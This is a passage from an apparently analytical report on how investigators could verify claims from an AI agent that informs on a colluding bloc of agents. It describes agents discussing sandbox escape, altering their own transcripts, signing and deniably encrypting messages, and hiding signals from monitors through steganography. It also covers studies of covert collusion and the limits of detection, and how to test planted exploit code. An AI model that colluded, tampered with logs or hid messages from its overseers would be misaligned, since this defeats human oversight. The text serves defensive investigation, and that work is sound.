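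The edit history was much less informative about who the agents were. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, but the agents chose those names, and one agent can use several. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen such a name. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or organizations linked to OpenAI web addresses, which is stronger evidence of who the agents were. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it.

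Nobody has established how the agents came to choose this wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using it, so later agents already knew where to go. In that case, no agent would have needed to tell another the location. A defector could still name the wiki for outsiders to check, but would have no invitation to hand over.

### Whether a message record is genuine

A defector might instead hand over its own archive of messages. It could have invented some, edited others or left out any that incriminate it.

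The best check is to compare the archive with a record that someone else keeps. Wijk and colleagues did this for the Hugging Face board. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

A random sample will expose an archive that is mostly fake, but it can easily miss a few forged messages. If 10 messages in an archive of 1,000 are forged, a sample of 100 misses all ten about 35 percent of the time. Those ten may be the messages that name the leaders. Investigators should therefore trace every message they intend to act on, and use the sample to judge the rest.

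Transcripts can be false too. Agents altered the recorded output of their tools in about 7 percent of the transcripts from the incident, or at least 96 transcripts. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler alterations.

If a defector could have changed its transcript, the transcript does little to corroborate its report. A guilty agent could make its transcript look innocent, and a false reporter could make it look as if another agent had replied. Some agents in the incident looked into editing the logs inside their own containers (the closed environments they worked in) and correctly concluded that the real record was elsewhere. Operators should keep the real record out of agents' reach by having a separate system copy each message as it passes and giving agents no way to write to the copy.

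### Signatures without a root of trust

Names on the Hugging Face board were no more reliable than names on the wiki. On July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages. Each posted a public key under its name so that others could check its signatures. By the end of the day at least 19 agents had posted keys, and the board held 429 signed messages, less than 1 percent of the total.

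These keys give a defector a good way to prove it took part in the conversation. Investigators pick a random sentence, the defector signs it, and they check the signature against the key on the board. An outsider who had read every message could not do this without the matching private key.

The scheme had no root of trust, so nothing reliably connected a key to an agent. Whoever first posted a key under a name owned that name. A single agent could have posted all 19 keys and held a conversation with itself, or an agent could have given its private key to another agent. The agents also did not always check signatures. One considered verifying a signature but ran the script it had received without doing so, and reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorization.

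Investigators could provide some of the missing trust afterwards by finding the transcript in which each key first appears. Having the platform issue each agent a key when it starts, and record which agent got it, would be easier. This would prevent agents from inventing nineteen members, though they could still lend out their keys.

### Messages that a recipient cannot prove

A signature is dangerous for a bloc that expects defectors, because anyone can verify it later. Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer (2004) addressed the same problem for people in *Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP*. They wanted online chat to resemble a private conversation, in which each person knows who is speaking but neither can prove afterwards what the other said. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

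1. The two parties exchange public numbers from which both can calculate the same secret, though an eavesdropper cannot. They sign these numbers, so each knows who is at the other end. They do not sign the messages that follow.
2. From the secret they derive an encryption key and an authentication key.
3. The sender encrypts each message and attaches a short code, calculated from the encrypted message and the authentication key. The recipient repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the message came from someone who has the key. Only two parties have it, and the recipient knows that it didn't write the message itself.
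4. The parties keep changing keys. They delete old encryption keys and publish old authentication keys.

The third step convinces only the recipient, because the recipient could have calculated a valid code for a message it made up. Publishing the old keys lets outsiders forge codes for old messages too. The signatures from the first step may show that an agent started an encrypted conversation, but not what it said.

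If a bloc used such a protocol, a truthful defector could hand over a complete archive without any cryptographic proof that the others wrote it. Investigators should not count the missing proof against the defector.

However, the protocol assumes that outsiders cannot tell whether the recipient forged the message. This is usually true when the recipient is a person, but an AI company may have a full record of what an agent received and computed. Suppose a log that the defector could not alter shows that a message arrived with a valid code and that the defector never computed that code itself. The message must then have come from someone else with the key, and outsiders can establish this without relying on the defector's word.

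### Messages that a platform can confirm

Message franking gives the recipient a way to prove a message to the platform that carried it. Facebook introduced it so that people could report abuse in encrypted chats that the company could not read. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart (2017) worked out its theory in *Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption*. In the basic version:

1. The sender picks a fresh random key and uses it to calculate a tag from the message. The tag works like a sealed envelope: it reveals nothing about the message, but the sender cannot later swap in a different one.
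2. The sender encrypts the message together with the random key and sends the result to the platform, with the tag on the outside.
3. The platform uses a secret key of its own to stamp the tag, along with details such as the sender, the recipient and the time. It forwards everything to the recipient.
4. The recipient decrypts the message and checks that the tag fits. If it doesn't, the recipient's software rejects the message, so a sender cannot get around reporting by attaching a bad tag.
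5. To report the message, the recipient gives the platform the text, the random key, the tag and the stamp. The platform checks that the text fits the tag and that the stamp is its own.

The platform learns only the messages that someone reports. Grubbs and colleagues require that a recipient cannot successfully report a message the sender never sent, and that a sender cannot send a message the recipient can read but not report. Encryption alone does not guarantee the first requirement, because with some methods a person can create one encrypted text that decrypts to two different messages under two different keys.

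A company whose agents all run on its own servers doesn't need franking, because it can keep readable copies of every message and stamp them with the sender and time. Franking makes more sense when agents from different companies negotiate over a shared platform and their owners want the contents kept private. A defector could then prove one incriminating exchange without revealing the rest of its messages. Outsiders would still have to trust the platform, since it holds the stamping key and could forge a stamp.

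Even a perfect stamp covers only messages sent through the platform. The Hugging Face agents were not supposed to communicate at all, but they did so through a software repository, where no franking system would have been running. Members of a bloc could also encrypt or disguise their text before sending it. The platform could then confirm that one agent had sent another a particular string or a routine status report, but not what the message meant.

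Agent platforms can make honest reporting easier by giving agents an approved channel with issued identities and stamped messages. Such a channel also makes traffic elsewhere more suspicious, because agents have less reason to communicate outside it.

### Collusion with nothing to hand over

Some agents can identify partners for collusion without a prearranged signal. Kaushik and colleagues put three, five or seven agents in a simulated workplace chat about a payments project. Two agents in each group were schemers who had to identify each other within 15 rounds while a monitor read everything. Without advice on how to signal, pairs of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents succeeded in 70 percent of the three-agent trials and 37 percent of the seven-agent trials, compared with 25 and 3 percent for random guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded without advice. With advice, Claude succeeded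 in 60 to 90 percent of trials, depending on group size.

The Gemini agents worked their cues into ordinary talk about the project. Monitors set to flag 5 percent of innocent agents caught between 17 and 45 percent of the successful pairs. When Kaushik and colleagues gave the monitors a description of the signaling strategy, as a defector might, the range rose only to between 27 and 54 percent. The prefix "zz" was a far better tip because a monitor can check whether a name contains it. With a description of a style, the monitor has to judge every sentence, and in a company with 100 agents, two of them colluding, a 5 percent false-positive rate would mean flagging about five innocent agents.

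They explain the gap with two thresholds. Let *E* be the strength of the evidence that a message, in its context, is a proposal to collude. A partner acts on the message when *E* is at least θ_C, and a monitor punishes it when *E* reaches a higher level, θ_D. Messages with θ_C ≤ *E* < θ_D recruit the partner and escape punishment. In the game with the vague hints, the agents playing the monitor recognized the attempt in 81 to 99 percent of their written reasoning. When they didn't punish it, they said the speaker could plausibly deny it. A defector who says "that was an invitation" may therefore be telling the monitor something it already believes. An intervention test could raise *E* if it showed that the partner behaves differently when the sentence is missing.

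In *Lying with Truths* (2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues studied colluding agents that posted only true statements on public channels, chosen so that readers would draw a false conclusion. This worked up to 74.4 percent of the time on commercial models and 70.6 percent on open ones. Fact-checking each post would find no errors. If the colluders planned the campaign together, a defector might still have the plan. The most useful parts to hand over would be the intended conclusion and the posts still to come, because investigators can compare them with what later appears.

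Agents can also collude by doing the same thing in parallel, like the pricing programs that keep prices high without exchanging a message. Investigators then have to work from the actions alone. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this when the agents' task has a clear score. It calculates each agent's regret, which is how much more that agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If the suspected colluders have less regret on average than the other agents, their group has an advantage.

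The researchers used this measure to test the effect of giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel without encouraging them to collude. They ran 19 models with and without the channel on the same ten versions of each task. A judge model rated the agents' conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the channel raised the average rating by 0.51. But the average advantage rose by only 0.31, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so it may not have risen. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, but chance alone would produce an increase in about half. In a follow-up with 50 versions, GPT-4.1-mini gained an advantage, though the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high.

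Even a genuine record of agents plotting does not show that they carried out the plot. The regret measure can't be applied without a list of the group's members, which Nakamura and colleagues assume the auditor already has. A defector with no messages to show could supply that list. Investigators could then check whether the named agents did better than other groups of the same size.

Cahyono's experiments show how agents can collude without agreeing to. Two agents checked each other's programming work. The rules let an agent accept the other's work only after seeing the complete log, but the logs were far too long for the channel between them. Accepting work based on a summary broke the rule but usually earned a reward. Pairs from three model families learned to do this, and the GPT-6-Luna pairs did so without an explicit agreement.

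After Cahyono told the agents that rewards had stopped, GPT-6-Luna pairs still accepted each other's unverified work in 56 percent of episodes, Gemini pairs in 97 percent and DeepSeek pairs in 100 percent. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion every time. This kind of reset may also destroy the only evidence of collusion, which is a good reason to save an agent's memory first.

After one partner was replaced, with no reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, while the remaining agent still did so in 56 to 99 percent of its decisions, depending on the model. The remaining agents seem to have learned separately that a summary was good enough, since an agent that was only returning a favor should have stopped when its partner disappeared. Two of the three models became stricter with a new partner, however. When the reward continued, collusion often returned, and in those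 two models it developed sooner than it did between two new agents.

A defector from such a pair can say which rule the agents are ignoring and why, though it has no password or archive to offer. Investigators can test that explanation by removing the reason. When Cahyono let the agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, the former colluders accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never did. The colluders had been skipping a step because the rules left them no alternative. That explanation would not apply to the ten reviewers if they had everything they needed to check a change properly and five of them still approved faulty ones.

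## Keys and decoders for hidden messages

The five reviewers might also coordinate through text that looks like routine work. Investigators could then have a genuine record of every message and still not know what the reviewers had told each other.

Suppose two people planning a surprise party for a colleague agree that an email opening with "Hi" means the party is on, and one opening with "Hello" means it is off. The colleague could read every email and learn nothing about the party, because both greetings are ordinary and only the planners know their second meaning. If the planners use each greeting about as often as they did before, their emails will look normal even under statistical analysis. But anyone who learns of the agreement can go back and decode all the old emails.

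An agreement like this is a steganographic encoding, and a defector might reveal it by handing over a decoder or a key. A decoder is the full procedure for turning the visible text into the hidden message. A key is a secret value that the procedure needs, so people who know the procedure still cannot read the hidden messages without the key.

### Testing a decoder on held-out records

Suppose an agent that schedules work writes a status report every morning. The defector says each report tells the bloc which of two reviewers, A or B, will approve that day's faulty change, and hands over a small program that reads a report and prints A or B. Investigators can test it in four steps:

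1. They save a copy of the program that nobody may change. They also write down which reports it applies to and which action each output predicts.
2. They pick held-out records, meaning logs that the defector has not seen. The records should date from before its report, and other agents should have written the messages and taken the actions.
3. One investigator runs the program on the reports without seeing what the reviewers did afterwards.
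4. Another lists what the reviewers did, without seeing the decoded messages. Then they compare.

If the program is worthless and both outcomes are equally likely, it will get 20 out of 20 right with probability (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. A bloc's decoder can be convincing without being perfect, since a worthless program would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 tests. A score of 15 or more is weaker evidence, because a worthless program would reach it about 2 percent of the time.

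These figures rule out only luck. If reviewer A handles 80 percent of the faulty changes, a program that always prints A has about a 1 percent chance of a perfect score. Investigators can test for this bias by pairing each decoded message with the action from a different day. If the shuffled pairs match nearly as often as the real ones, the program's matches only reflect the reviewers' habits.

The visible text may also reveal the answer, for instance by mentioning that B is on leave. Someone without the decoder should therefore try to predict the same actions from the reports alone, and the decoder should do clearly better. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) takes a related approach, detecting hidden content by checking whether access to a signal changes an agent's decisions, so it doesn't need a collection of text known to be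 innocent.

Some defectors will have seen every message their key opens, because they shared the key with only one partner. Investigators can then hold back actions instead of messages, choosing actions the defector could not have observed.

A genuine decoder can fail if the company has not kept the exact text. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, hid short messages in responses from two open models, using three methods. Having another model reword the responses destroyed all 104 messages that depended on the model's choice of tokens and 103 of the 104 that depended on its choice of synonyms. Simply removing invisible characters destroyed the messages that used them. A company that stores only summaries or tidied copies of its agents' messages may therefore have erased the evidence. Some decoders also need the prompt and the version of the model that produced the text. Before counting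 a failure against the defector, investigators can ask it to identify an old message whose meaning it remembers, then check whether the decoder recovers that meaning from their copy.

### Why readable output is weak evidence

Investigators should test a decoder's predictions even when it turns a month of dull reports into a readable message such as "Approve the logging change on Friday", because the readable words may come entirely from the decoder. For example, a decoder with a codebook of 1,024 phrases could convert each stretch of text into one of them, so any document, even a cafeteria menu, would decode into well-formed phrases. Investigators should also run the decoder on text from agents that cannot have belonged to the bloc. If that text also decodes into a plan for sabotage, the decoder's output is worthless as evidence of collusion.

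Even a properly built decoder may produce output when no message is left to read. In Dimgba and Williams's experiment, the decoder for the token method still produced some output after the rewording. Of the 946 bits they could compare with the original messages, 469 (49.6 percent) were correct, about what would be expected by chance.

### How much text a key has to explain

A key that turns meaningless letters into English is more impressive than a codebook of ready-made phrases, but a very short message might still look sensible under a wrong key. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), worked out how much text is needed before only one key is likely to give a sensible reading. This length is called the unicity distance:

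unicity distance = key entropy / redundancy per letter

Key entropy measures how many keys there are to choose from. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and its entropy is 128 bits if all of them are equally likely. Redundancy measures how predictable the language is. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries about 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because English speakers can often guess what comes next (a *q* is nearly always followed by a *u*). The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy.

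The formula comes from counting wrong keys. Only about one in 2^(3.2*N*) strings of *N* letters is sensible English. If each wrong key produces a random string, about 2^(128 − 3.2*N*) wrong keys will give a sensible message by accident. At 30 letters, that is roughly four billion keys. At 40 letters it is one key, and at 50 the chance that even one exists is about one in four billion. The unicity distance is therefore 128/3.2 = 40 letters. Shannon used a lower estimate of English redundancy, about 2.3 bits per letter, which would make the distance 55 letters.

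In a free codebook, by contrast, the author can give each of 1,000 words any of 1,024 meanings. Each entry is a ten-bit choice, so the codebook has 10,000 bits of freedom and a unicity distance of 3,125 letters, or about 600 words of decoded English. Someone who writes the codebook after reading the reports can extract almost any shorter message from them.

Shannon concluded from this that a proposed solution is trustworthy if it explains much more text than the unicity distance, and "highly suspicious" if it explains about that much or less. His examples included the ciphers that enthusiasts claimed to have found in Shakespeare. A key that passes this test is very unlikely to work by coincidence, but a bloc could have designed it to reveal a harmless false message.

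The relevant length is that of the hidden message, which can be far shorter than the text around it. In Dimgba and Williams's experiment, the synonym method hid only one to four bits in each response. At that rate, a 40-letter message spelled out at 4.7 bits per letter would take 47 to 188 responses, so a month of daily reports might not be enough.

The calculation also rests on the idealized assumptions that all sensible messages are roughly equally likely and that wrong keys lead to a random selection of strings. Shannon found that these assumptions worked well for several standard ciphers. For one that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, he calculated a distance of about 27 letters. In practice, a 30-letter message nearly always had a single solution, while a 20-letter message usually had several. But he explicitly excluded codes from the formula, so the codebook figure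 is only a rough guide. A codebook becomes testable only as words recur, because its writer can give any meaning to a word that appears just once in the reports without contradicting anything else.

The unicity distance also doesn't measure how hard it is to find the key. Forty letters may be enough to identify a 128-bit key in principle, but no one could try every possible key. A defector who supplies the key makes that search unnecessary.

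The bigger problem is that a bloc may have no reason to write hidden English. Agents rigging an auction only need to agree on who should win. For this reason, Ghanem (2026) designs the experiments in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* around hidden messages of one to three bits per round. If a two-bit message names one of four reviewers, every possible key gives a valid name. The message has no redundancy, and Shannon showed that investigators may then never be able to identify the right key, however much text they collect.

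Correct predictions can make up for the missing redundancy. Each correct prediction of an even two-way choice eliminates about half of the wrong decoders, so it replaces one bit of redundancy. Twenty correct predictions leave about one wrong decoder in a million. That is enough if investigators froze a single decoder beforehand, but it is no evidence if the author could adjust a 10,000-bit codebook to fit the same 20 outcomes, because an enormous number of codebooks would fit them.

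### Messages that nobody wrote

A dispute over the Book of Genesis shows how a flexible method can pass what looks like a careful test. In 1994 Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg published a study of words formed by taking letters at equal intervals from the Hebrew text, such as every fiftieth letter. Any long text contains many such words by chance. For example, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues found "mail" close to "bombs" in the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" (*Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, 1999).

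The 1994 study went further and reported that the names of 32 famous rabbis, who lived long after Genesis was written, appeared in the text unusually close to the dates of their births or deaths. The researchers compared the true dates with shuffled ones, as in the test of the status reports, and put the probability of such a good result by chance at 1 in 60,000.

McKay and colleagues traced the result to the list of names. Each rabbi had many possible names, nicknames, acronyms and spellings, and the study used fewer than half of them. Removing four of the 32 rabbis weakened the result from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30. To show how much freedom the choice of names gave, McKay and colleagues made their own list, keeping 83 of the original names, dropping 20 and adding 29. The new list produced a one-in-a-million result in the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, and nothing of interest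 in Genesis. Witztum objected that the new list broke the rules behind the original. McKay's group replied that most of those rules had first appeared nine or ten years after the original list.

They also asked Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history, to choose names for the same 32 rabbis without consulting the original list. If Genesis had contained the code, it should have appeared with his names too. With them, 23 percent of the shuffled sets of dates did at least as well as the true dates on the most favorable of the study's four measures. For 26 rabbis that the study had not used, the figure was 40 percent. A third attempt, in which Emanuel followed the original researchers' practices as closely as he could, gave 25 percent.

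The shuffled dates were also a flawed control because, whatever the text, the true dates gave more name-and-date pairs to measure than about 98 percent of the shuffled sets. McKay and colleagues could not show that this explained the result, but a different shuffling test, proposed by the statistician Persi Diaconis, gave results hundreds of times weaker. The text of Genesis was fixed throughout, but the choice of names could still affect the result. Similarly, freezing the defector's program is not enough if someone can later decide what counts as a match. "Move the boxes at dusk" could describe a file transfer, a software release or a change of reviewer. Investigators should fix in advance which reports they will decode, which actions count and how soon an action must follow. If the output is still vague, they can give an outsider a mixture of true and shuffled actions and ask which ones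 fit the messages.

### What investigators can detect without a key

Investigators trying to find hidden messages without waiting for a defector would have many hiding methods to look for. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) counts 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 methods of detecting them.

Dimgba and Williams measured how uneven detection can be. They made three versions of each of 104 ordinary responses, one for each hiding method. They set their detector to raise few false alarms, and it flagged one of the 104 ordinary responses.

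| Version of the response | Flagged, out of 104 |
|---|---|
| No hidden message | 1 |
| Choice of tokens | 51 |
| Choice of synonyms | 1 |
| Invisible characters | 104 |

The system therefore flagged innocent responses as often as responses with a message hidden in their synonyms, a likelihood ratio of 1. At a more sensitive setting, it destroyed 72 of the 104 synonym messages by rewording the responses it flagged, but it also reworded 35 of the 104 innocent responses.

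Ghanem's August 2026 paper proposes a detector for groups of agents that belong to different companies, where nobody can look inside everyone's models. It would use only messages, tool calls and timing, and combine five kinds of evidence:

- whether an agent's output is statistically related to later outcomes, such as who wins an auction, across many runs
- whether that relationship disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled
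- whether the wording differs from what is normal for the context
- whether the timing of messages and actions forms a pattern
- whether the choice and order of tool calls does

Ghanem would set the alarm threshold using innocent runs, so that only 1 percent or 0.1 percent of them trigger it. Ghanem also plans to test the detector against groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents that keep changing their encoding to avoid it. These experiments have not yet been run, and the paper labels its accuracy figures as placeholders.

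Its mathematical limit does not depend on them. Let α be the false-alarm rate and let ε measure how far the statistics of the colluders' visible behavior differ from those of innocent behavior (the relative entropy, in units called nats). Then, for any detector that sees only that behavior,

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and an ε of 0.005, no detector can catch more than 6 percent of cases. If a detector has access to only a quarter of the messages, the limit falls to 3.5 percent. Differences add up over independent messages, so 100 messages that each contribute 0.005 would raise the limit to 51 percent. But if the hidden messages leave the statistics unchanged, ε stays at zero and more data does not help. Someone with the decoder does not face this limit, just as a guest who knows what "Hi" means can read the party emails however ordinary they look.

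A company that runs the models itself can also examine their internal activity. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on this activity from committee discussions with and without collusion. They then tested the probes on blackjack games in which some agents secretly signaled information about the cards. For each of four open models, the best way of combining the probes' scores ranked colluding games above honest ones 99 to 100 percent of the time.

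Claude models that read only the transcripts could not tell colluding games from the others without a few examples of the signaling method. When Claude Sonnet got examples from the committee discussions instead, it caught 11 of 20 colluding games. This suggests that a defector with no key could also help by supplying a few old messages with their meanings, which might be enough to help a monitor recognize others.

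*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* casts doubt on the probes' results by showing that the published probe could not distinguish colluders from agents that had refused an instruction to collude. Given one of each, it ranked the colluder as more suspicious only 46 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The probe had mostly learned to recognize the instruction, so in a real group it might flag an agent that had refused to collude.

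A probe trained on agents' own choices did better, catching 45 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, compared with 5 percent for the best reader of the agents' public positions. But a probe's alarm does not show what an agent said, whom it told, or what the group plans to do next.

### Shared material a defector could surrender

A private encoding is useful only if the sender and receiver use the same one. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate agents often chose the same broad kind of scheme but rarely matched on every detail without shared material. A bloc that hides its messages therefore often has something a defector could hand over, such as a file, an earlier conversation or a set of instructions that all its members received.

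A defector that has lost the key can still help investigators find it. Suppose it remembers that members copied the key from a certain file in March. Investigators can look for an old version of the file in the company's backups and freeze whatever decoder they find there. They can also check which agents opened the file. An agent may have had an innocent reason to open it, but that becomes much harder to believe if the agent's later messages decode into correct predictions on held-out records.

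## Planned exploit code

A defector says the bloc will break into the company's login server on Friday night, and hands over the script the bloc plans to use. Engineers run the script on a copy of the server, and it gives them administrator access without a password. They should fix the server, but they still don't know whether the bloc exists.

A vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviors that lets someone violate a security policy, according to CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws. An exploit takes advantage of one, and people usually call it a proof of concept when it serves only to demonstrate the flaw. The script might support three claims:

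1. The login software has the flaw.
2. The code works against the company's own server.
3. The bloc planned to use it.

The first two do not always go together. CERT/CC distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it, because some flaws matter only in certain configurations. The script might break into a standard installation but fail against the company's server because an administrator has switched off the feature it needs.

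A good test can settle both of these claims, but it shows little about the third, because the script runs the same way regardless of who wrote it or what they wanted it for. *Adaptive Exploit Generation against Security Devices and Security APIs* (2024) calls a proof of concept irrefutable evidence that an attack affects a system, but adds that criminals and legitimate testers use the same collections of exploits. As far as anyone can tell, most known flaws are also never used in an attack. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic's search for flaws and found that attackers had exploited two.

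### Checking the flaw and the code

Software companies receive reports of flaws from strangers every day, and investigators can borrow most of their routine:

1. The defector names the software, its version and settings, and the effect the code should have.
2. Investigators build a copy of the server with the company's real settings and no real data. They put a random string in a file that only an administrator can read.
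3. They run the code. If it returns the string, it got in, and it has done no harm.
4. They fix the flaw on the copy and run the code again. If it still works, either the fix failed or the code relies on a different flaw.
5. A second team repeats the test on its own machines.

The copy needs strong isolation. CERT/CC's *Technical Analysis* describes a firewalled network of virtual machines (simulated computers) and warns that containers generally isolate programs less well. The second team matters because the first may have made a mistake in the setup. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* accepts a report as credible once the software's maker, or an analyst who is neither the maker nor the reporter, confirms the flaw.

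The rerun in step 4 is a useful control, but it doesn't prove the server is now safe. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) examines patches that two leading models wrote for six serious vulnerabilities. The patches often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Engineers should also try variations on the script.

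Even when the code runs as promised, whether a fault counts as a vulnerability can also be a matter of judgment. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities, with code to reproduce them, to the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with about thirty billion installations. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. Theein remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Investigators should check a defector's patch at least as carefully as its exploit.

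If other organizations use the same software, the company should report the vulnerability to the software's maker. In coordinated disclosure, the finder and the maker agree on when to publish. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* says that they typically leave out the proof of concept to slow down attackers.

Two pieces of standard advice on handling vulnerability reports work badly when the reporter is a defector. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with the NSA and foreign partners, recommends showing the fix to the finder, who can check that it works. A defector that still serves the bloc would then know exactly what had changed, so an outside analyst should do the checking. CERT/CC advises analysts to presume that a report is credible, since doing some extra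 work on a bad report is better than rejecting a good one. That presumption makes sense for a flaw in a server, but much less for an accompanying accusation against forty agents.

### Why a working exploit proves less than it used to

When exploits took skilled people weeks to write, an agent with one had probably got it from elsewhere. Now the agent may have quickly written the code itself. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that proofs of concept used to be a really complicated part of a reporter's work, but now they take "just a prompt or two".

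Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that language models found under 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code. It had standard analysis tools but no specific instructions.

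The public catalog of vulnerabilities has grown accordingly. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries for 2026 by early November. This count is a rough guide because it depends partly on who assigns the entries. Linux, for example, began registering thousands of routine bug fixes in 2024 (Epoch AI, 2026). But Epoch also shows a large jump around April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as able to find vulnerabilities on its own.

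An agent that wants an exploit may not need to discover a flaw, because people are fixing flaws much more slowly than models are finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public list had 5,276 vulnerabilities as of November 2, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed and 4,866 were with the maintainers. Some projects now discuss unfixed flaws in public. Since October 26, curl has required reporters to post flaws of low or medium severity on its open issue tracker. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains the change as a way for overloaded maintainers to survive. Investigators should search such trackers before they assume that a flaw that a defector reports is secret.

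Duplicates are also a warning that people outside the bloc may already know about the flaw it plans to exploit. They made up 1,654 of the 7,349 entries on Anthropic's list, or 23 percent. Some may be the same flaw entered twice, but VulnCheck's explanation is that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw.

All this lowers the likelihood ratio. If true reports come with a working exploit 60 percent of the time and false ones 40 percent of the time (invented figures), a working exploit raises confidence in the report from 20 percent to only 27 percent. Real blocs will presumably have more exploits too, but that won't restore the ratio, because when nearly every agent can produce an exploit, having one does little to distinguish true reports from false ones.

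Investigators can estimate how easily an outsider could find the flaw that the defector's script exploits by asking ten innocent agents to look for flaws in a sealed copy of their server. If five of them find it, the script is nearly worthless as evidence of a bloc. The script is somewhat stronger evidence if the agents find twenty other flaws but never that one, though a lucky outsider could still have written it.

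### Tying the code to a plan

Evidence for the third claim has to come from outside the code, and investigators can start with the date of the script. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same fingerprint, so publishing the hash lets someone prove later that the file already existed, without revealing its contents in the meantime. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published hashes of the details of many unpatched flaws and promised to reveal the details after the fixes. If a log from March contains the hash of the defector's script, the defector did not write the script last week to satisfy investigators, though it might still have written it alone in March.

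The defector would help more by committing to the plan itself in writing, for example by stating that the script will run at two o'clock on Saturday morning from three named accounts. Investigators should count every such prediction, including those that fail. They could then repair the real server and leave an isolated imitation that still has the flaw where the attackers expect to find it. An attack at the stated time from the stated accounts would support the third claim far better than any test of the script. The defector must have no access to other systems in the meantime, or it could launch the attack itself. If no attack occurs, the attackers may have noticed the repair or become suspicious when the defector went silent.

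If investigators have authenticated the bloc's own records, those records can also connect the code to other agents. A message that says "the script is ready" is some evidence, but a two-week history in which four agents test the script, complain about errors and send back corrected versions is much harder to make up afterwards. Investigators can run the old versions and see whether they fail in the ways the agents described.

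Code already placed in a system is evidence of an act as well as a plan. CERT/CC's definition of a security incident includes an attempted violation of a security policy, and a break-in script scheduled to run automatically on the login server would seem to qualify whether or not a bloc put it there. The server's logs should show which account added the script. Investigators should save a copy of the script and those logs before they remove anything, and check whether the defector could have used that account.

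The choice of target can also support the defector's report. A script that deletes only the approval records of the five reviewers the defector has named fits the report much better than one that breaks into a login server, which any attacker might want to do. But a false accuser could write the script to fit, so it supports the report only if it contains details the defector could not have supplied alone, such as a password that only another member had.

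CERT/CC says one sign of a poor report is that it doesn't explain what the attacker would gain beyond what they already had. It is also useful to ask what the agents in a reported plot would gain. If the five reviewers can already approve any change to the login software, they have little reason to break into the server.

### The costs of asking for code

Exploit code can attack the person who tests it. UT Austin RSOC's *The exploit was real. The trap was hiding in its dependencies* (2026) describes a campaign that two security companies uncovered in mid-2026. Someone had posted apparently ordinary exploit demonstrations on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that installed ChocoPoC, a program that gave outsiders control of the tester's computer. The harmful part was in the dependencies, the extra packages a program needs to run, so someone who carefully read only the exploit could have missed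 it.

Attackers have used this trick before. SecurityWeek mentions a Leiden University study that found hundreds of malicious GitHub repositories posing as proofs of concept, and a 2021 warning from Google that North Korean hackers had sent malware to security researchers after gaining their trust. A defector is also asking investigators for trust, so they should run its code only on machines they can erase, with no outside connection and with their own copies of any packages it needs. If the code won't run under those conditions, they can ask for a simpler version.

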